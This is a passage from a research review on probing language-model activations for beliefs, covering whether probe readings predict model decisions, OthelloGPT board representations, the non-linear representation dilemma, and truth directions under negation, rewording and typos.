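| Expected cost of a miss against a false alarm | 1.00 against 0.75, so act | 0.50 against 0.75, so don't act |

A model with a belief of 0.25 should therefore act in all three framings at r = 4 and in none at r = 2. Smolin and Wilder also used r = 9 and r = 19, which correspond to thresholds of 10% and 5%.

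They then tried to explain all 16 outputs with one hidden number per case, z, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed

logit Pr(act) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), where logit(z) = log[z / (1 − z)]

The logit converts a probability into log odds, so 0.5 becomes 0. The constant βⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. A large βⱼ makes the switch from not acting to acting sharp, and αⱼ and βⱼ together determine where the switch happens. When a model reports a probability as a number, that number scatters around z itself, which ties z to the ordinary probability scale.

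Smolin and Wilder estimated these constants from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from part of the model's outputs and used it to predict the rest. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability judgements, and the judgements from the decisions. They scored the forecasts by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the forecast puts in the right order. Concordance extends the AUC to outputs with more than two values.

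Highly capable models reached a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, and the forecasts accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in their outputs. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Coherence broadly rose with general capability, and weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves made almost no difference, so in these settings one number per case is enough to predict most of what a capable model does.

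### New framings, single reports and separate runs

A forecaster who has already seen a model take many bets might just have learned its betting habits. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a zero-shot test, in which they predicted decisions in a framing they had left out when fitting the constants. This requires a rule that covers all three framings:

logit Pr(act) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. As an illustration, take α = 0 and β = 5. With z = 0.25, the model acts 81% of the time at τ = 20% and 12% of the time at τ = 33.3%, whichever framing the prompt uses. For the most capable models the forecasts stayed very accurate in the unseen framing, in an unseen domain, and when both were new. AUCs were close to 1, and the forecasts accounted for about 60 to 80% of the variation. Weaker models lost much more accuracy in these tests.

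In the strongest models, most of this belief can be recovered by asking for a probability. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from only the model's reported numerical probability. For the best models, the resulting forecast retained over 90% of the predictive performance they got from all the other outputs together. The reported probability was a noticeably poorer guide in weak models.

Weak models were also sensitive to framing. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder don't regard a framing effect as proof that a model has no belief, and this seems right. A model that is consistently reluctant to bet can still be more willing to bet on likely events than on unlikely ones. An observer can predict its choices by accounting for the reluctance, but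 will often get them wrong by taking the stated odds at face value.

Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline to answer whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B almost never declined until the threshold reached 80%. They tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. So paraphrasing an instruction can determine whether a model's confidence has much influence on its choices, at least in a model of this size.

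Another complication is that beliefs can change as a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. For a given case, about half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a related experiment, outputs that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions that followed another, but outputs that followed the same piece as the decision usually predicted it better.

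A model's beliefs about the same case can therefore differ partly between runs. A test of a probe should take the reading and the action from the same run, or average over many runs. Otherwise the probe could read one run accurately and still seem to fail because the action came from another.

Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about a yes-or-no unknown, and their prompts asked for reasoning before each answer. A capable model could write down an estimate, compare it with the threshold and act accordingly. Its behaviour would be coherent, but the belief might exist mainly in the written reasoning and not in any lasting internal state. Smolin and Wilder looked only at outputs, so their experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

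### When confidence and choices disagree

Other studies find a looser connection between what models say about their confidence and what they do. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), including Wilder, asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis, which the models could decline to give. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5 on four sets of medical cases.

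If the stated probability includes all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, the diagnosis should add no further information. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, and diagnoses it in 20 of them. If the condition is more common among those 20 than among the other 80, the diagnoses used information that the stated probability left out.

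This happened in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, though the amount of missing information was often small. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Higher stated probabilities also generally went with choices that made more sense if the patient was ill. In nine combinations, the choices clearly shifted this way at every step. In six others, the data were compatible with a weaker version of the pattern. Only Llama on the fever cases clearly did not fit the pattern.

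Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities obeyed the laws of probability. For example, a patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks for each possible value of another symptom, weighted by how likely each value is. All the models fell well short of this, and the ones whose decisions best matched their stated beliefs weren't consistently more coherent. A belief can apparently guide action while being fairly incoherent, so a probe's coherence score may be a poor guide to whether the probe will predict what a model does.

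Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They measured seven models' confidence about future events and then had the models bet on those events at the odds from Metaculus, a forecasting site. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side that its confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet the other way in a majority of cases. Most of the models had handled bets on a fair coin well, so they could do the arithmetic.

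Deference to the market's odds can't explain why the models bet on the opposite side from the one their stated confidence implied. A model that moved part of the way towards the market's odds would still be on the same side of them, and one that moved all the way would have no reason to bet. The models' bets did agree with each other, with a correlation of about 0.9 between bets placed under two different instructions about how to value money. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models were consistent in their actions but not with their stated confidence. A stable belief may also have guided the bets, and the questions about confidence may have failed to measure it.

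In two further experiments, Pal and colleagues tested whether models use a search tool when they are unsure of an answer, and whether they give way to a user who challenges them. Low confidence generally made both more likely, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models confidence was almost unrelated to searching. Good calibration, meaning that a model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, was a weak predictor of consistency, with an average correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.51 for task performance.

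These findings are partly compatible with those of Smolin and Wilder. Pal and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of their confidence questions allowed only a one-letter answer. They also judged each bet against the best one for the stated confidence, whereas Smolin and Wilder's main analysis allows each kind of decision its own threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes models for which this difference matters. Their stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering questions even when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty. They would have done much better by declining whenever their stated confidence was low. A forecaster who had learned how rarely they decline could predict that they would keep answering, although the belief alone would suggest more caution.

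*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that size alone doesn't improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics does. Still, the most capable models seem to behave coherently enough for a belief to predict what they do, at least in simple decisions. In weaker models, a probe might read a belief correctly and still predict the wrong action, because the task's wording so strongly affects how the model acts on that belief.

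### A test across encodings

Smolin and Wilder changed how they asked for a decision, but they described each patient in exactly the same words every time. And they inferred beliefs from outputs, while most probing studies compare their readings with facts and not with actions. The question of whether a reading from activations predicts behaviour under another encoding needs elements of both kinds of study:

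1. Write each content in two encodings, say English and French.
2. Fit a probe to the English activations, and fit the link between its readings and the model's actions in English.
3. Leave both unchanged, apply the probe to the French activations, and predict what the model does in French. The actions should include plans or bets as well as verdicts of true or false.
4. Predict the same actions from the model's answers alone, without using activations.
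5. Steer along the English truth direction while the model works in French, and check whether its actions change as the belief would require.

The comparison in step 4 stops a probe from getting credit for what anyone could learn by asking the model. In the strongest models, a probe will find it hard to outperform the stated probability, because a single one reveals so much about the model. A probe may add more where a model states its confidence badly or has a reason to misreport it. Yamin and colleagues found information in models' actions that their stated probabilities lacked, and Kumaran and colleagues found that activations just before the answer contained more about confidence than either the model's own report or its output probabilities.

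Overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a model acts the same way in English and French on 950 contents out of 1,000. Predicting that it will do the same in French as in English is then right 95% of the time, so a probe that is right 94% of the time is the worse predictor. But if the probe is right on 910 of the 950 unchanged cases and 30 of the 50 changed ones, it predicts a change in 60% of the cases where behaviour changes and in 4% of the cases where it doesn't. That is information the English answers alone could not provide. The probe would still have to predict the model's behaviour in French better than asking the model one question in French does.

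## Can the choice of encoding decide whether a belief is found at all?

When a probe fails, the model may lack the information, or it may hold it in a form the probe can't read. These two explanations are hard to tell apart in a language model, because researchers have no independent record of what the model represents. They are easier to tell apart in a small network trained on the board game Othello. The moves so far determine exactly what is on the board, so researchers can check every probe reading against the true board and every predicted move against the rules.

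### One board, two descriptions

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, with Black going first. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has the same design as a language model, but with only 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. It learns to predict the next square from a list of squares such as "E3". The training data don't include the rules or mention a board.

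The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly at every layer, but non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, got nearly every square right. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but trained probes to classify each square as holding the current player's disc, holding the opponent's disc, or empty. With these labels, a linear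 probe was enough to classify the squares accurately. The table shows the share of squares that each probe got wrong at its best layer.

| Labels | Probe | Trained network | Untrained network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 1.7% | 25.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Current player's, opponent's, empty | Linear | 0.4% | | Nanda and colleagues |

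Following one square through a few moves shows why the labels matter. Suppose, to simplify, that two numbers in the activation encode the relevant information. The first, r, is 1 if the disc on the square belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, t, is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

| What has happened | Player to move | Disc | Owner | (r, t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
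| Starting position | Black | black | current player | (1, 1) |
| Black plays elsewhere | White | black | opponent | (−1, −1) |
| White plays and flips the disc | Black | white | opponent | (−1, 1) |
| Black plays elsewhere | White | white | current player | (1, −1) |

Black's first move changes the disc's owner from "current player" to "opponent" but doesn't change its colour. White's reply then changes the colour, while the owner remains "opponent". We therefore need to know whose turn it is to convert between owner and colour. The disc is black when r × t = 1 and white when r × t = −1.

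A linear probe can't multiply r by t. It computes a score a × r + b × t + c, and it would have to give both black rows a positive score and both white rows a negative one. But the scores of the two black rows add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two white rows, so no choice of a, b and c works. Reading the owner is easy, because the score can simply be r. If the network had stored colour directly, the linear probe would have found colour and missed ownership. (Empty squares are empty under both descriptions, which helps to explain why the linear probes for colour weren't completely useless.)

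A researcher who used only linear probes and the obvious labels, black and white, would have wrongly concluded that OthelloGPT barely keeps track of the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In hindsight, it is more natural to describe each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, because the rules are the same for both and the network can use one set for either player. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which supports this description without relying on the probe.

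### Editing the board

Both groups tested whether the network uses the board their probes read. They changed one square in the network's representation of the board, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing.

Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps until their non-linear probe's output matched the new board, and repeated this at several layers. Nanda and colleagues just added a vector in the direction of their linear probe at each layer. Each figure is an average over 1,000 positions.

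| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, using the non-linear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc, using the linear probe | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, using the linear probe | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The edits on unreachable boards are especially good evidence, because the network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from any game in its training data. In this small setting, the board state read from the activations predicts the network's behaviour, and editing that state changes the behaviour as expected.

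Both descriptions pass this test because, at any given moment, turning a black disc white is the same edit as transferring it to the other player. Changing only the information about whose turn it is would distinguish them. Legal moves depend on who owns each disc, so a network that uses ownership should keep predicting the same moves, while one that uses colours should switch to the other player's moves.

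### How the network works out the board

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of OthelloGPT, in which the network updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. This account is incomplete late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board was. They suggest that the network has a shortcut for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation late in the game still worked, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. So a representation that can be read accurately can influence the output without being its only cause.

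The network also may not have one general procedure for updating the board. Reverse-engineering work suggests that it combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, although it could have a compact procedure as well. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a blog post based on a bachelor's thesis, defines rules that each check whether a certain number of one player's discs lie in a certain direction before one of the other player's. This affects when the board will be right more than whether the network uses it. The editing experiments bypass the rules and test only the second step, so they can't show that the rules will produce the correct board from an unusual series of moves.

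Later work makes it less likely that only one network represents the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama-2. They reached accuracies of up to 99% and found that the models had learned very similar board features. Their method doesn't need labels, so it should depend less on a researcher's first guess about the right description. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that even the successful linear probes miss some structure, because they treat each combination of square and owner separately even though squares and owners are distinct concepts.

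### A map that fits anything

Although a more flexible probe can find a board that a simpler one missed, a sufficiently flexible probe will also find things that aren't there. If every sentence produces a different activation, a long enough lookup table can assign any label to any sentence, including "true" to "Paris is in Belgium", and score perfectly against whatever labels its designer chose.

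Philosophers know a version of this problem as the triviality argument. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever its states can be matched with the program's, then almost everything runs every program. A rock passes through a series of physical states over an afternoon, and we can label these as the steps of a chess program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes Chalmers's reply that the system must also have parts that affect one another as the program's parts do. The rock fails this test because changing one of its states wouldn't lead to the moves the program would then make.

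Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions on a neural network don't offer the same protection if researchers place no limit on the map between the network and the account of what it computes.

Their main example with language models is completing text like "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Ann". A simple algorithm for this task works out whether the giver was named first or second, stores that position as its only inner variable, and outputs the other name. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher takes the variable's value from a second sentence, in which the giver was named first, and transfers it into the run on the Ann and Ben sentence. The algorithm would now answer "Ben", and the test succeeds if the network does too. The share of successful tests is called interchange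 intervention accuracy.

The transfer requires a decision about which part of the activation holds the variable. The usual method, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, is to rotate the activations from both runs, replace part of one with the same part of the other, and rotate back. Training finds the rotation that gives the most successes. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a map that could be any reversible function, and proved that some such map gives a perfect score for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

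- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network is big enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables to fit.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map recover the whole input from an activation, and so compute any variable an algorithm might derive from that input. The third lets the map produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires after an intervention. The map therefore performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve its input and pass on the answer.

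The same trick works on belief attributions. A belief that guides an answer is an inner variable in some account of how the network reaches that answer. With an unrestricted map, two accounts that attribute quite different beliefs to a model could therefore both pass every intervention test, as long as they agree on the model's ordinary answers.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that can't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. They used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly, even though their weights were random. It also matched the two trained models that had failed to learn the task, though less well. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the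 most flexible map gave nearly perfect results from the start of training.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in another form, but if they also allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

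### Restricting the map in advance

One response is to fix the permitted maps before looking at the results, much as Smolin and Wilder required that a stronger belief always make action more likely. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does this by allowing only linear maps of bounded size in its definition of a representation. Linear maps are a reasonable choice because, as Geiger and colleagues note, if a linear map can read some information, later parts of the network can probably read it easily too.

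Restricting the maps to linear ones mostly worked in Sutter and colleagues' experiment. As the largest model trained, the linear maps' success rose roughly in step with the model's ability and became nearly perfect only at the end. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself on the task, so even a rotation may account for some of the measured success.

A bigger weakness of the "linear probes only" rule is that the same Othello network can pass or fail depending on how the labels describe the board, so researchers would have to fix the description in advance as well. Someone who tries twenty descriptions and reports the one that a linear probe can read has still searched flexibly, even though the probe is restricted. Nanda and colleagues' description is credible because it also passed the editing test and because the attention heads fit it.

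Some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that encode each symbol as the direction of a vector and the symbol's position as the vector's size. They know of no case in which a pretrained large language model uses such an encoding for a variable that drives its behaviour. Linear probes are therefore a sensible default for language models, but a linear probe's failure is not good evidence that a belief is absent.

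### Control tasks and untrained networks

Another safeguard is to measure how well the same probe does when there is nothing to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks, in which a researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains the probe on those. For a probe that identifies nouns and verbs, each word in the vocabulary might get a random part of speech. They define

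selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that does almost as well on random labels as on real ones may owe its real score to its capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, meaning that their accuracy fell further when the labels were random.

This comparison can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that activations contain nothing that helps predict the random labels. However, each word's random label depends only on which word it is, and activations usually contain that information.

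A better control tests for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a problem when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform it, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Like the wording floor, this control rules out only one alternative explanation.

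Untrained networks provide another baseline. In Othello, the comparison clearly supports the non-linear probe for colour, which got 25% of squares wrong in an untrained network and under 2% in the trained one, so training must have added most of the information the probe used. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps scored perfectly on both trained and untrained networks, so a perfect score isn't evidence that the trained network has learned the variable. It may still have done so, but researchers need a harder test to find out.

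### Success on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network may implement every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they argue that such a match explains little unless it helps predict what the system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether those two answers agree. If we credit the child with a general grasp of sameness, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to help us make such predictions.

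Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind. In their main experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences, and the untrained networks passed. When the test sentences used none of the training names, even the most complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter network. On the trained one, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

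This is the most convincing of the safeguards, but it worked only when the test used new names, not just new sentences. Even then, a flexible map might compute the giver's position itself, because a trained network probably represents unfamiliar names more regularly than an untrained one does. Running the same test on a trained network that can't do the task, such as either of the two small Pythia models, would be a natural check, but Sutter and colleagues report the test with new names only for the largest model.

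The relevant new case for testing a belief is the same content in another encoding. Refitting the map from internals to beliefs for each encoding would restore the flexibility that the test was supposed to remove.

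## Does the reading hold when a statement is reworded or negated?

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion requires a probe to give the same reading for any paraphrase of a sentence and the opposite reading for its negation. Only a transfer test, which applies a probe trained on plain sentences to negated ones, shows whether an attribution made under one wording carries over to another. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in another form. A refitting test checks for this by training a new probe on the negated sentences. If that probe also fails, the information is probably missing, or at least this kind of probe can't find it.

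### Early probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes almost entirely on sentences without "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, an early open-weight model from Meta, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Depending on the layer, the probes classified 81 to 83% of plain science sentences correctly, but only 37 to 41% of the negated ones.

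Herrmann and Levinstein then trained new probes on more data, including the plain versions of the test sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on the negated science sentences rose only to between 53% and 60%. In a later paper, they summarise all these results as a drop from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

They concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not more generally. That was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the first probes did worse than guessing on negated sentences, since a probe that had found nothing relevant to them should get about half right.

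### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the scores below chance with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = m + t·G + t·p·P

Here m is the average activation for statements of the same topic and form, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. P is a polarity-sensitive direction. Among affirmative statements, the true ones lie further along it than the false ones, but among negated statements the order is reversed.

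As an invented example, let G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 2), and ignore m. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements then points along G + P = (1, 2).

| Statement | t | p | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Belgium | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Belgium | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
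| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong, while G gets all four right. The product t·p is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so P tracks whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not".

When G and P are at right angles, the affirmative probe gives a negated statement the score

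t × (|G|² − |P|²)

where |G| and |P| are the lengths of the two directions. If P is longer, the probe ranks negated statements backwards. If G is longer, it ranks them correctly, and if the lengths are equal, it can't separate them at all.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions to statements on topics such as cities, chemical symbols and inventors, each in an affirmative and a negated version. They tested the directions on a topic left out of the fitting. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, G was accurate for both versions, while P was accurate for affirmative statements and got nearly all the negated ones wrong. The researchers found the same structure in Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B.

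A classifier based on G correctly labelled 94% of statements on unseen topics. Logistic regression did just as well when its training data also included negated statements, so training a probe on both forms is mostly enough for it to handle negation.

*Social Priors* (2026) applies the two-direction method to a larger model, Qwen3-32B, then uses the resulting truth direction unchanged on fine-tuned versions of that model. Each version treats one description of a world as true and three rival descriptions as false. Negating the claims should therefore lower the reading for the accepted description and raise it for the other three, as it did in all 12 testable cases.

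### The layer matters

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested each probe on negated statements. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that in almost every pair of a true and a false statement, they ranked the false one as more likely to be true. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both forms.

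Poulis and colleagues also measured each direction's share of the truth-related variation in the activations. At layer 7, P accounts for about 38% and G for about 10%. If the directions are at right angles, these shares are proportional to |P|² and |G|², so their ratio is close to the 4 to 1 in the invented example. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied in a closely related model, both shares are about 33%. By layer 16, G accounts for more than P. The two-direction picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

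Poulis and colleagues suggest that early probes capture surface features, such as whether a sentence contains a "not". That seems too dismissive, because the model can't represent Paris and France as belonging together unless it has already retrieved where Paris is. More likely, the model retrieves the fact in the early layers and applies the "not" afterwards.

The probe scores about equally well on affirmative statements at every layer from 4 onwards, so someone who chooses a layer by that score could easily pick one where the probe inverts on negated statements. To avoid this, they would need to test the probe on some negated statements too when choosing the layer.

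The choice of layer may also affect comparisons between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, for six topics. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Four kinds of probe gave similar results in the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the probes.

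Capability probably matters, but these results don't show how much. Any AUC above 0.5 counted as a success, so a reading barely better than chance would pass. Bao and colleagues also took the readings for the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions in balance. Readings from a few layers later might have transferred on more topics.

### Compound statements, sums and questions

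A direction that handles negation also works, though less reliably, on statements joined by "and" or "or". Bürger and colleagues trained on affirmative and negated statements and tested on compound ones, such as claims about which countries two cities are in. Their classifier got 75% right on average, compared with 70% for logistic regression. In Bao and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, every probe did better than chance on both "and" and "or" statements, but "or" was clearly harder than "and" on three of the six topics.

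Statements that involve counting are harder still. Poulis and colleagues tested statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country, such as exactly two out of five being in Germany. A probe trained on these five-city statements reached an AUC of 0.82, so the model's internals held much of the information. But a probe trained on lists of two cities was nearly perfect on those lists and scored only 0.57 on lists of five. Probes trained on lists of three cities already did worse than those trained on two, perhaps because the model can check whether two cities are both in the country without counting.

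A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, reached an average AUC of 0.96 on statements about cities at layer 25. Yet it did much worse on sums with two operations, and a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. A truth direction can therefore transfer to an unrelated subject but fail on a harder version of the same task. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' answers, so the models may have been unable to do the harder sums, in which case they had no correct belief for a probe to find.

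Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual statements, probes trained with this prompt were almost at right angles to probes trained on the bare statements, and transfer dropped sharply at some layers. Different wordings of the request led to very similar directions, so the exact phrasing seems to matter little.

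The word "Answer" seems to be essential to the shift, since removing it brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements. At that point in the prompt the model is about to give its answer, so the probe may be detecting that answer. Irrelevant words before the statement, with "Answer:" still at the end, also moved the direction, though not as far.

Bao and colleagues took probes trained on simple factual statements and applied them to question-and-answer pairs from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. On MMLU, they did about as well when three of the five worked examples in the prompt were wrong as when all five were right.

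In another test, 55% of Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers to quiz questions were right. Keeping only the answers that a probe classed as true raised this to 64%. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers but also 65% of the wrong ones, so it is a weak filter for errors. It may still detect belief accurately, because the model may well believe some of its wrong answers, and the probe should accept those.

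### Typos, odd word order and translation

Most of these results come from transfer tests. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues instead trained a new probe after every change, to see whether true and false statements remain separable at all when the wording becomes unusual. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. Their data were Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of questions paired with right or wrong answers. They made five kinds of change:

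- between one and five typos in random places;
- stray punctuation marks, from one every 25 characters to one every 5;
- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have";
- negation, which reverses the truth label;
- machine translation into French and Spanish.

To measure how unusual the new text was, Haller and colleagues used its perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

exp[−(1/N) × Σᵢ log P(token i, given the earlier tokens)]

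A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. For OLMo, whose training data are public, high-perplexity texts also tended to contain phrases rarer in those data.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the simple statements, but it fell as typos, punctuation and odd word order made the text less probable. Most of the other models followed the same pattern, although the two Gemma models showed little decline on several datasets. Translation lowered the AUC without making the text noticeably less probable. Negation had no effect on the new probes. Haller and colleagues infer that Levinstein and Herrmann's trained probes were at fault rather than the model's representations.

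Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of a line relating AUC to perplexity. The slope was steepest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, but this is doubtful evidence that larger models are more brittle. They describe the slopes as standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, and some of theirs reach −5. If the slopes still depend on each model's range of perplexities, a model with a narrower range will have a steeper slope for the same fall in AUC.

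Comparisons within a model are safer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 86% of standard exam questions correctly in both world history and sociology, but the slope was −2.04 for history and −0.57 for sociology. This may be partly because the history questions were about ten times as long.

A fall in a new probe's score doesn't always mean that the model has lost a belief. Five typos in a short sentence can make a city's name unrecognisable, so the sentence no longer expresses the same content to any reader. Haller and colleagues also probed the original layer throughout. If the model needs more layers to process garbled text, a later layer might have given a better reading.

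### Do the reading and the answer fail together?

Haller and colleagues compared the probes with the model's own judgements. They showed the model six worked examples, asked whether a statement was correct or incorrect, and calculated

P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(incorrect)]

from the probabilities it gave to the two options. The table shows the slopes for three Llama models on the simple statements. A more negative number means a faster decline as the text became less probable.

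| Model | The two kinds of probe | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 and −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 and −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 and −1.53 | −0.37 |

The model's own judgements got worse faster than the probes in the two smaller models, but more slowly in the 70B model. So even with a new probe for each wording, the reading may overstate how well a small model will judge unusual text and understate how well a large one will.

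For Llama 3.1 8B, Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis using only exam questions that the model had answered correctly in a standard test. Scores were higher on these questions but fell at least as fast as on the full set. The slope steepened from −0.53 on all questions to −0.67 on this subset for the non-linear probe, and from −0.59 to −0.67 for the model's own judgements. The standard test used the original wording, so it doesn't show whether the model would still have chosen the right answer after the changes.

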